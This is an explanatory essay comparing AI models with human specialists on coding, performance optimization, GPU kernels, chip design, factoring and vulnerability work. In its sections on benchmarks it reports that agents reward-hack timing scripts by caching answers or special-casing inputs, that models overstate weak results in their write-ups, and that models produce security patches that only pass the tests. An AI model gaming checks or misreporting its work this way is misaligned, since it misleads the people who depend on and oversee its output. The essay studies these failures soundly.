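The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and it has grown faster since. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set has few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR first reported about 14.5 hours but lowered the estimate after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less (METR, 2026).

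On 8 May 2026, METR added a measurement for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, putting the task length at which the model would fail half the time at 16 hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that solves nearly all of them produces too few failures for METR to estimate that length.

Even as a lower bound, Mythos Preview's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" changes the comparison with people. The stronger hypothetical baseliners also succeed half the time at 16 hours, and their odds of success fall more slowly with task length than those of GPT-5 or Opus 4.5. If Mythos Preview's odds fall at least as fast as the baseliners', it matches or beats them on tasks of up to 16 hours. Poor incentives alone could once have explained why models seemed to outperform people on METR's tasks. For that explanation to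 hold now, well-paid newcomers would have to succeed at considerably more than half of the 16-hour tasks, whereas the measured success rate for newcomers is 22% on the fitted curve. That's possible, but it's a large difference to attribute to pay.

METR released a set of longer tasks in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of about seven to ten hours. People who could get 80% of 16-hour tasks right would still be more reliable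 than that model at that length.

The update also includes work that can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers judge the designs, so this is closer to a test against specialists with full context. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

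Figures from inside AI companies suggest that models do much worse on ordinary work than on tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's real work with METR-style estimates for the same models. At 80% success, the companies' horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter. Naam extrapolated the METR-style estimates from other benchmark scores, not METR's measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But if these ratios are even roughly right, missing context can't fully explain the gap, because it slowed METR's contractors by a factor of 18 at most, on jobs of a few minutes.

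## What specialists find when they grade AI work

A test runs a piece of code and compares the result with what the test's author expected. It catches only the mistakes that the author thought to look for, and it usually doesn't check how the code is written. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they also care whether it repeats something the project already has and whether the next change will break it.

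*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task was to write a new function, LOG_WARNING, and send every warning in the program through it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error, the output channel the function writes to. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. Under the task's grading criteria, bypassing the function in this way is a reason to reject the model's change.

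The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses only tests to grade models on 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. Three developers from a pool of 93 checked each problem beforehand. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty and rates the benchmark "flawed". If that's right, a gap of a few points between two high scores is weak evidence that one model is better.

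The tests can also reject good work. A model that renames a method while fixing a bug may fail because the tests still call the old name. A model could also pass without solving anything by finding the human fix in the project's later history, so Epoch AI deletes that history before each run.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much these test scores differ from maintainers' judgement. METR asked four current maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would merge them, meaning accept them into the project's main code. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes were solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and most had passed the benchmark's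 tests.

Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which ones they were. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose work the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

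Adjusted merge rates were on average 24 points lower than the test scores, and unadjusted rates were 35 points lower. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so it could easily be off by 13 points either way, which METR's margins of error don't include. An error of that size would put the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points, so its size is uncertain, but an error in the baseline is unlikely to explain all of it.

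The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it's impossible to tell whether the project or the person was unusually strict. Fussiness over final details doesn't explain the overall result. METR also asked how far each change had got towards being mergeable and tried counting anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human changes reached that level, but the models' scores were still only around half their test scores.

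Maintainers who rejected a change gave a main reason:

- it didn't fix the problem, or had bugs;
- it broke other code;
- the code was of poor quality, for example too long or at odds with the project's conventions.

Whether poor quality counts as unreliability is debatable, because the code may still work. The other two are plain errors that the tests missed. METR found that a growing share of the failures concerned quality. Maintainers accepted hardly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

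METR warns against taking the 68% and 23% figures to mean that specialists outperform models by a factor of three, because people usually revise their changes after a reviewer objects, while the models had one attempt without feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already in their own projects. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because projects normally require tests.

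A general engineer could pass a maintainer's objections back to the model, and many of the rejected changes would probably get through on the second attempt. But the specialist who objected would then be partly responsible for their correctness. An engineer with no such reviewer has to think of the objections alone, though METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems without a reviewer.

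The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Maintainers' merge rates seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if we count only the models that were the best of their time. So we can't tell from the trend whether today's models have closed the gap between test scores and merge rates. The gap was large for the last model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose time horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions, though both figures are rough.

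### Putting the maintainer's standard into a benchmark

More recent scores come from FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the LOG_WARNING task. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. The company had more than 20 open-source developers build 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each task, the maintainer wrote a rubric of grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would reject a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

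Some criteria are ordinary tests, and others cover what those tests miss. One kind runs the model's own new tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the bug they were written for. Another checks that the change touches only the necessary files. A language model grades qualities such as readability. Lu and colleagues also had each author try to cheat the rubric with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, then write a valid but unusual one to check whether the rubric wrongly rejected it.

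In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the hardest 100, in a slightly revised version that gives zero to runs that unfairly used the internet. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced harder tasks. The reference solutions written for them change 89% more lines of code on average, and there are 43% more blockers.

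| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

These scores understate how often a maintainer would accept the work. A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of acceptable solutions must be at least as high as the score. If acceptable solutions earned 85% of the points on average (an invented figure), Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% would mean about 54% of its solutions were acceptable.

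Cognition has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's results because it sells Devin and trains its own coding models. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises the company's newest model with its FrontierCode score, which was within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a 64% lower cost. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a short review of the earlier version, gives the verdict "not enough info". The newer results at least don't look arranged to flatter the company, since SWE-2 lost more than half its score and fell from third to sixth among the eight models listed.

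FrontierCode has no human baseline, which makes it much less useful for comparing models with specialists. Specialists would not necessarily score 100%, because some of their merged work might fail the rubric. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition reports that its checks often found subtle cases that solutions taken from the projects had missed. One of its agents also found a security hole in a project's own version.

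### Work judged by the people who normally do it

Early in 2026, Epoch AI's researchers began testing models on tasks from their own jobs, where they know what a good result looks like. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* counts a task as completed only if its author would want to use the result in practice, and none of the few tasks tried met that standard. In one of them, an AI agent had to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. It managed part of the task but made a mess of the footnotes.

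A larger round in October tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the score is the share of rubric items met, and that Epoch would judge an employee on the same items. At 100%, Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and any of the work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

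In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two are roughly level on the index that Epoch computes from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

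The 82% is an average score, not the share of tasks the models got right, and both models' reliability was zero. The choice of tasks contributed to that result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once a model can do them, the models will keep failing the rest. Much of the work also isn't software engineering, and the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

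Hong found that two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data center. No model on any task met the standard of employees, who do the job every week, so the contractor's level must be lower than the employee standard, at least for this kind of work. This is a single task, but the result agrees with what happened when outside contractors and maintainers fixed the same issues in METR's own code.

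### Which faults a newcomer would miss

None of these graders gave the same AI work to people new to the field, so we don't know what newcomers would have caught. Some of the faults are easy to see without specialist experience. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

Other faults don't show up when someone runs the program, but a good general engineer might find them by reading the code. Spotting the LOG_WARNING shortcut, for example, takes a feel for how code changes over time, which isn't specific to jsonschema. FrontierCode 2.0 also has tasks in which the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part nearby has the same bug. A newcomer may stop once the reported case works, while a maintainer may remember the other part. The newcomer can partly make up for this by asking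 the agent to search for other instances, if they think of it.

Project conventions are harder. Cognition says users expect changes to reuse what the codebase already has, even when they don't ask for it, but a newcomer who doesn't know a function exists can't notice that a change duplicates it. Written guidelines help only partly. The original FrontierCode prompts included each project's rules on testing and style, and models still failed many of the tasks.

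Newcomers are most likely to miss faults that come with a convincing explanation. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could use. In 22% of the runs, the tested model couldn't return any answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who runs such experiments regularly would suspect the limit first, but a newcomer would take the failures for an interesting result, much as most participants in the experiment by Ma and colleagues accepted a circular model.

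Models also overstate weak results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but the models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. A specialist who knows roughly how large a gain to expect can see that this one is small, while a general engineer without that knowledge has little reason to doubt the write-up. Asking the model for a second opinion may not help much, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

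## Fast code, GPU code and chip design: models against specialists' own solutions

The speed of a program can be measured, so grading it doesn't depend on opinion. Often a developer who knew the program well has already made it faster, and a benchmark can time that developer's version against a model's. Such benchmarks compare models with specialists more directly than most do. However, they test the model alone, without a general engineer to steer it or catch its mistakes.

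### Speeding up real software

Making software fast takes knowledge that most programmers rarely need. A specialist first has to find where the program spends its time, which is often somewhere unexpected. The fix may be a better algorithm, or it may depend on the machine, such as storing data that is used together close together in memory, or running work on several processor cores at once. In Python libraries such as pandas, which handles tables of data, the specialist may have to rewrite the slow part in a lower-level language such as C.

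*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks, each based on a past change that made software in one of ten open-source codebases much faster. The agent gets the code from before the change and a script that runs the slow operation. It succeeds if its version gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the developer's. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) has 498 similar tasks from nine Python libraries, graded on a scale instead of pass or fail.

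Suppose an operation takes 60 seconds, the developer's change cuts it to 12, and the model's change cuts it to 50. The developer's speed-up is 60/12 = 5 and the model's is 60/50 = 1.2, so the model's score on SWE-fficiency is 1.2/5 = 0.24. The same result fails on GSO, where the model needed to cut the time to about 12.6 seconds to pass.

The first scores were poor. On GSO, the best model, Claude 4, succeeded on less than 5% of tasks, although about 70% of its changes were correct. On SWE-fficiency, the best score was 0.225, from Claude Opus 4.5. Shetty and colleagues found that agents often misjudged which parts of the code were slow, changed compiler settings to little effect, or added a shortcut for the exact input in the script. With ten attempts per task, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 21% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4% of those that needed lower-level languages. Giving it a description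 of the developer's strategy raised its single-attempt success rate to only 5.7%, so a general engineer who knew the right plan couldn't have relied on that model to carry it out.

By June 2026, the best score on LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page was 0.348, from MiniMax M3, an open model. The score is a harmonic mean (the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score), so a few bad failures lower it a lot, and 0.348 doesn't mean that M3's code typically ran at a third of the expert's speed. A change that breaks the tests gets the same score as no change, so if the expert made the program 20 times faster, the model gets 1/20, or 0.05. A model that matched the expert on nine tasks and failed that one would average 10/(9 + 20), or 0.34, but would get 90% under GSO's rule.

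*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), a July audit, found that the ten worst tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in SWE-fficiency scores. It also contains the best evidence that models can match specialists at this work. It compared ten public sets of AI solutions with the developers' own changes on 450 tasks from the two benchmarks, and on 384 of them (85%), at least one AI solution matched or beat the developer's.

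That could happen without any single agent doing well. If the ten succeeded independently, each would need to match the developer on only about 17% of tasks. Their successes probably cluster on the easier tasks, so the real average is likely to be higher. The joint figure is still useful in practice, because a general engineer can run ten agents, time the results and keep the fastest. The submissions predate the models of autumn 2026.

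The human baseline was also unreliable. When the auditors reran the developers' changes on four types of Google Cloud machine, the changes met the benchmark's own rules every time on 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, but on only 39 of GSO's 102. The comparison uses those 450 tasks. On a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, the developers' changes met the rules every time on 11 of 140 tasks, and many of them barely affected the running time.

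A deeper problem with using these benchmarks to compare reliability is that they include only tasks where a developer found a speed-up. The human therefore scores 1.0 on every task by construction, and developers' failed attempts don't appear. On the other hand, the developer wasn't competing to write the fastest code and may have stopped at a version that colleagues could easily maintain. So the scores measure how often models equal specialists' successes, but not how often a specialist would succeed if asked to speed up a slow program.

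### Code that only looks fast

Agents sometimes exploit the way a test is scored instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a timing script runs the same calculation several times, an agent can store the first answer and return it on every later run. The measured speed-up is large and the answers are all correct, but the code is no faster for a user who has new data each time. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts on GSO were hacks that the correctness tests missed.

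A hack rate of 30% makes it risky to run ten agents and keep the fastest result. Ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one hack, and a hack may well be the fastest of the ten. If some of the winning solutions in the July audit were hacks, the true share of tasks on which an agent matched the developer is below 85%.

Benchmark designers have added defences against hacks. SWE-fficiency rejects code that reuses stored answers across timing runs or checks whether it is being benchmarked. But it has no hidden tests, as *PerfAgent* (2026) points out, so an agent can tailor its changes to the script it sees. GSO's leaderboard now has a second score that penalises hacks. An automatic detector looks for them by comparing each change with the tests and the developer's solution. An engineer with a new problem has no specialist's solution for that comparison.

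Even researchers who look for hacks need help from specialists. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on twelve tasks and found that large speed-ups could come from measurement errors or shortcuts. One performance expert reviewed the suspicious results, and the paper acknowledges that some borderline cases are open to interpretation.

A general engineer can catch the cruder hacks by reading the change or by using new data on each run. Other shortcuts are harder to judge. A separate code path for sorted data is a real improvement if most users' data is already sorted, and a maintainer is more likely to know whether it is. GPU specialists can also calculate the shortest time a kernel could take, which is easy but may not occur to a newcomer. If a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes and the chip's memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 4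 milliseconds. A measured time of 1 millisecond means that the kernel skipped some of the work or that the timer is wrong.

### GPU kernels

Much of the skill in writing a kernel is keeping the GPU's threads, the small tasks it runs in parallel, supplied with data. Neighbouring threads should read neighbouring addresses so the chip can fetch the data together. Intermediate results should stay in the small, fast memory close to the processors. Recent Nvidia chips also have tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers very quickly, but only if the kernel arranges the data to suit them.

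*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 250 machine-learning tasks and compares their kernels with PyTorch, the standard library for such work. Its score, fast_*p*, is the share of tasks on which the model's kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch. fast_1 therefore includes every correct kernel that is faster than PyTorch, while fast_2 includes only those more than twice as fast.

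PyTorch is a stronger baseline for some operations than for others, because it doesn't have a specialist's solution to every task. To multiply large matrices, it normally calls kernels that Nvidia's engineers have tuned over many years. For an unusual sequence of operations, it runs ready-made kernels one after another, and probably nobody has tuned that particular combination.

The first results fit this difference. According to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026), the best models beat PyTorch on 12% of single operations, 36% of short sequences of operations and 12% of complete networks. Ten rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the sequences from 36% to 72%. But the models rarely used tensor cores. They had also seen few examples of specialists' work, since CUDA makes up about 0.07% of one large collection of code used to train models.

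Sequences of operations are easier to speed up because a kernel can fuse the steps. Suppose a program doubles every number in a large array and then adds one to each. If the steps run separately, each one reads the whole array from memory and writes it back. A fused kernel reads each number once, does both calculations and writes the result, which halves the memory traffic. Fusing helps most when a task is memory-bound, meaning the chip spends its time waiting for data. PyTorch has an optional compiler that can do much of the fusing automatically, so beating the library without its compiler is weak evidence of specialist skill.

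*KernelBench-Verified* (July 2026) found that models could beat PyTorch run without its compiler on memory-bound tasks whose steps could be fused. They rarely beat automatically compiled code on compute-bound tasks, which are limited by the chip's calculation speed. Models were therefore best at improving code that nobody had tuned, and seldom beat code that specialists had spent years on.

Robertson's Mojo kernel and the agent-written winners of the MLSys contest are among the exceptions. They show that agents can reach that level, but not how often, because people chose to publish these successes. The benchmark scores may also overstate models' ability, because Sarkar's planted mistakes easily got past a check like KernelBench's.

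### Hardware description code

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in special languages, and Verilog is one of the most common. It looks like an ordinary programming language, but its lines describe parts that all work at the same time. Storage elements called registers take in new values on each tick of a clock, and the signals between them have to settle before the next tick. If a value arrives one tick late, the output can be wrong even though every formula is right. Specialists also write testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and check its outputs. Testbenches matter more than tests do in most software, because a mistake in a finished chip often can't be repaired.

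Human experts wrote the 783 problems in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), or CVDP, which cover 13 categories of design and verification. For the design problems, a testbench checks whether the model's circuit works. The experts' work therefore sets a standard of correctness but not a speed for models to match, and the score doesn't measure how often a hardware engineer would pass at the first attempt.

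The best models of 2025 passed at most 34% of the code-generation problems on the first attempt, and they did especially badly at writing testbenches. A general engineer relying on one of them would have received mostly wrong designs, and the model's tests would have been a poor way to find out which ones were wrong.

Two projects from April 2026 used only part of CVDP. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) is a system in which several agents write and check a design, and *Arch* (2026) is a new hardware language meant for use with AI. Both started from the same 302 problems, which exclude all 187 problems about writing testbenches and assertions (statements that must always hold in the circuit) because grading those requires a commercial simulator. *Arch* also drops 15 problems that involve, for example, fixing a bug in an existing circuit or using as few logic gates as possible.

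Those choices are reasonable for tools that generate new designs, but a specialist's experience probably matters most in finding bugs, shrinking circuits and deciding what to test. Even a perfect score on the 302 problems wouldn't show that a general engineer could safely send a model's design to a factory.

### The factoring records of September 2026

The strongest counterexample comes from outside the benchmarks. An RSA number is the product of two large prime numbers, and RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding them. In 1991, a company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of these numbers as a challenge. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier on Security, 2020) reports that a team factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in February 2020, using about 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines.

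That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke Lu's record by using idle GPUs to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number 34 bits longer than RSA-260 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two prime factors and credits Claude with helping to find them.

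Lu used the number field sieve, the method behind the 2020 record, which factors a number by finding two squares whose difference is a multiple of that number. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a 260-digit number, the program has to collect billions of partial results, called relations, and then solve a very large system of equations to combine them into squares.

Lu also started from existing software, CADO-NFS, the open-source program that the 2020 team had used, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's write-up. Devin agents helped to move its most computationally demanding parts to GPUs, tune the settings and organise the run. The run took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, though it used spare capacity at no marginal cost, according to the write-up quoted on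 Hacker News. Lu estimates that collecting the relations cost about a tenth as much as with the best publicly known methods. Weis also adapted existing software for GPUs, and that run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*.

This was hard engineering. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. That would be around 8,000 core-years with the 2020 methods. Two engineers with agents did this and more within a month, after specialists had held the record for six years.

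But Lu had worked on this kind of problem before. Scientific American also reports that in 2019 Lu found a factor of a Mersenne number (a power of two minus one) with more than 25 million digits. Weis's post doesn't describe the author's training, so we can't use it as evidence of what a newcomer can do. Both engineers used their companies' GPUs and built on an algorithm and software that specialists had developed. *Is RSA broken?*, a site that monitors such results, classes the new records as faster engineering, not a mathematical break. We don't know what the 2020 team would have achieved with the same agents and GPUs.

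The factoring task also suits agents unusually well, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two primes. In the model of drafts and repairs, *d* is therefore 1 for the final answer, whoever checks it. During the work, an agent can count how many valid relations the GPUs find per hour and keep any change that raises the count. A fast kernel or a new circuit can't be verified so simply, so success at factoring is weak evidence of how well agents would do at either.

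### Where specialists still lead

Specialists no longer have a clear lead in finding faster versions of ordinary software, as long as someone can afford to run several agents. They probably still have a clear lead in telling a real improvement from a hack. An engineer who can't tell the difference may deliver a patch that runs faster in the timing script but doesn't help users.

In the most recent comparison with finely tuned code, from July 2026, specialists also led on compute-bound GPU kernels. On memory-bound sequences of operations that nobody has tuned, models can outperform the standard library, at least when the library's compiler isn't used. Engineers using agents now hold the factoring record, though at least one of them already had relevant experience.

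Chip design is the hardest of the three areas to judge. Specialists had a large lead in 2025, but coding models have improved so much since then that a score of 34% is a poor guide to how the models of December 2026 perform. If specialists still lead anywhere in chip design, it is most likely in verification, where the 2025 models were weakest and which the later tests on 302 problems don't cover.

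## Security and proofs of correctness

Suppose a web shop lets customers open their invoices at a web address that ends in the invoice number. The page shows the right invoice and passes every test its developer thought of. But the server never checks who is requesting the invoice, so a customer who changes the last digit sees somebody else's. The flaw could go unnoticed for years, because honest customers only click on their own invoices.

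A kernel that returns wrong numbers usually causes a problem that users can see, but a security vulnerability may do no harm until an attacker looks for it. Because the attacker chooses the inputs, tests on typical inputs are weak evidence that a program is safe. An engineer from outside the field has to think of things no ordinary user would try, and may get no warning of a mistake until data is lost.

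### How often AI-written code is unsafe

The first experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model that is now several generations out of date. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people did security-related programming tasks, some with the assistant and some without. Those with it wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller effect. 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with the assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. Neither experiment compared general engineers with security specialists.

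Later tests attacked code that models had written without a human. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked models to write 392 small server programs, ran ordinary tests on them, and then tried known attacks. The best model at the time wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, all of which an engineer relying on the ordinary tests would have accepted.

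A 2026 test used much newer models and a harder task, repairing known vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious, complicated flaws in real software. Depending on the run, a model had one attempt, could retry after feedback from a checking program, or could explore freely. The prompts also varied in style, accuracy and completeness. A repair counted as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change what the program did.

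Both models had a low success rate. Mierczuk and colleagues had expected them to fail or create new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, and the results were even worse. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Some repairs quietly changed the program's behaviour. The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, conclude that such repairs need oversight from engineers who know the codebase.

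These results probably overstate how often a careful engineer with an assistant would fail. The flaws were chosen for their difficulty, and some prompts were deliberately wrong or incomplete. No people attempted the same repairs, and human patches can be incomplete too. But a general engineer would find these failures hard to catch, because the program still runs, the tests pass and the original attack may no longer work.

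### Finding flaws in other people's code

Models are much better at finding flaws. A publicly reported vulnerability usually gets an entry in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers also saw disclosures rise during the year, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

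Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in these totals to people using AI to search for flaws, and many of the flaws they find are old, so the totals don't mean that software became twice as dangerous in a year. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed roughly constant.

The best public record of one such search comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and had scanned more than 1,000 by May. Its public dashboard lists 37,966 possible vulnerabilities as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

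Only 7,349 of them appear in the dashboard's ledger, which tracks what happened to each finding. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity worked out:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
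| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The ledger's figure of 217 undercounts repairs. The dashboard also lists 629 findings for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. By that count, maintainers have repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the 217 as damning, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it counts only findings whose ledger status is "fixed". Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

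VulnCheck also reads the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. That surely happens, and Garrity had earlier identified 18 flaws that had already been fixed when Anthropic reported them. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of the duplicates repeat the company's own findings.

### Sorting, rating and repairing

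Nearly 38,000 findings have led to only a few hundred repairs, mostly because people have to do the work after the search. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings, judge whether they are real and write reports. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, only about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%). The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix, for example because no attacker can reach the faulty code.

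Maintainers have had very different experiences with the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports and found no false positives (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*).

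The two maintainers may have been answering different questions. The scanner builds a version of radare2 that stops as soon as it uses memory it shouldn't, then looks for an input that makes this happen. The report includes that input and the crash log, so any competent engineer can repeat the crash. Deciding whether the crash is a security problem takes more knowledge. If only the computer's owner can supply the input, an attacker gains little from it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists questions that maintainers are well placed to answer, including whether an attacker can reach the component and whether the flaw lies outside what the project promises to protect.

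Claude was also much less reliable at judging how serious a flaw is. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity suspects that a better prompt, written by someone who knows how to rate severity, would close part of the gap. Even that prompt couldn't contain everything a company needs to decide what to fix first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should base that decision on evidence of real attacks, which of their own systems are exposed and what a break-in would cost the business.

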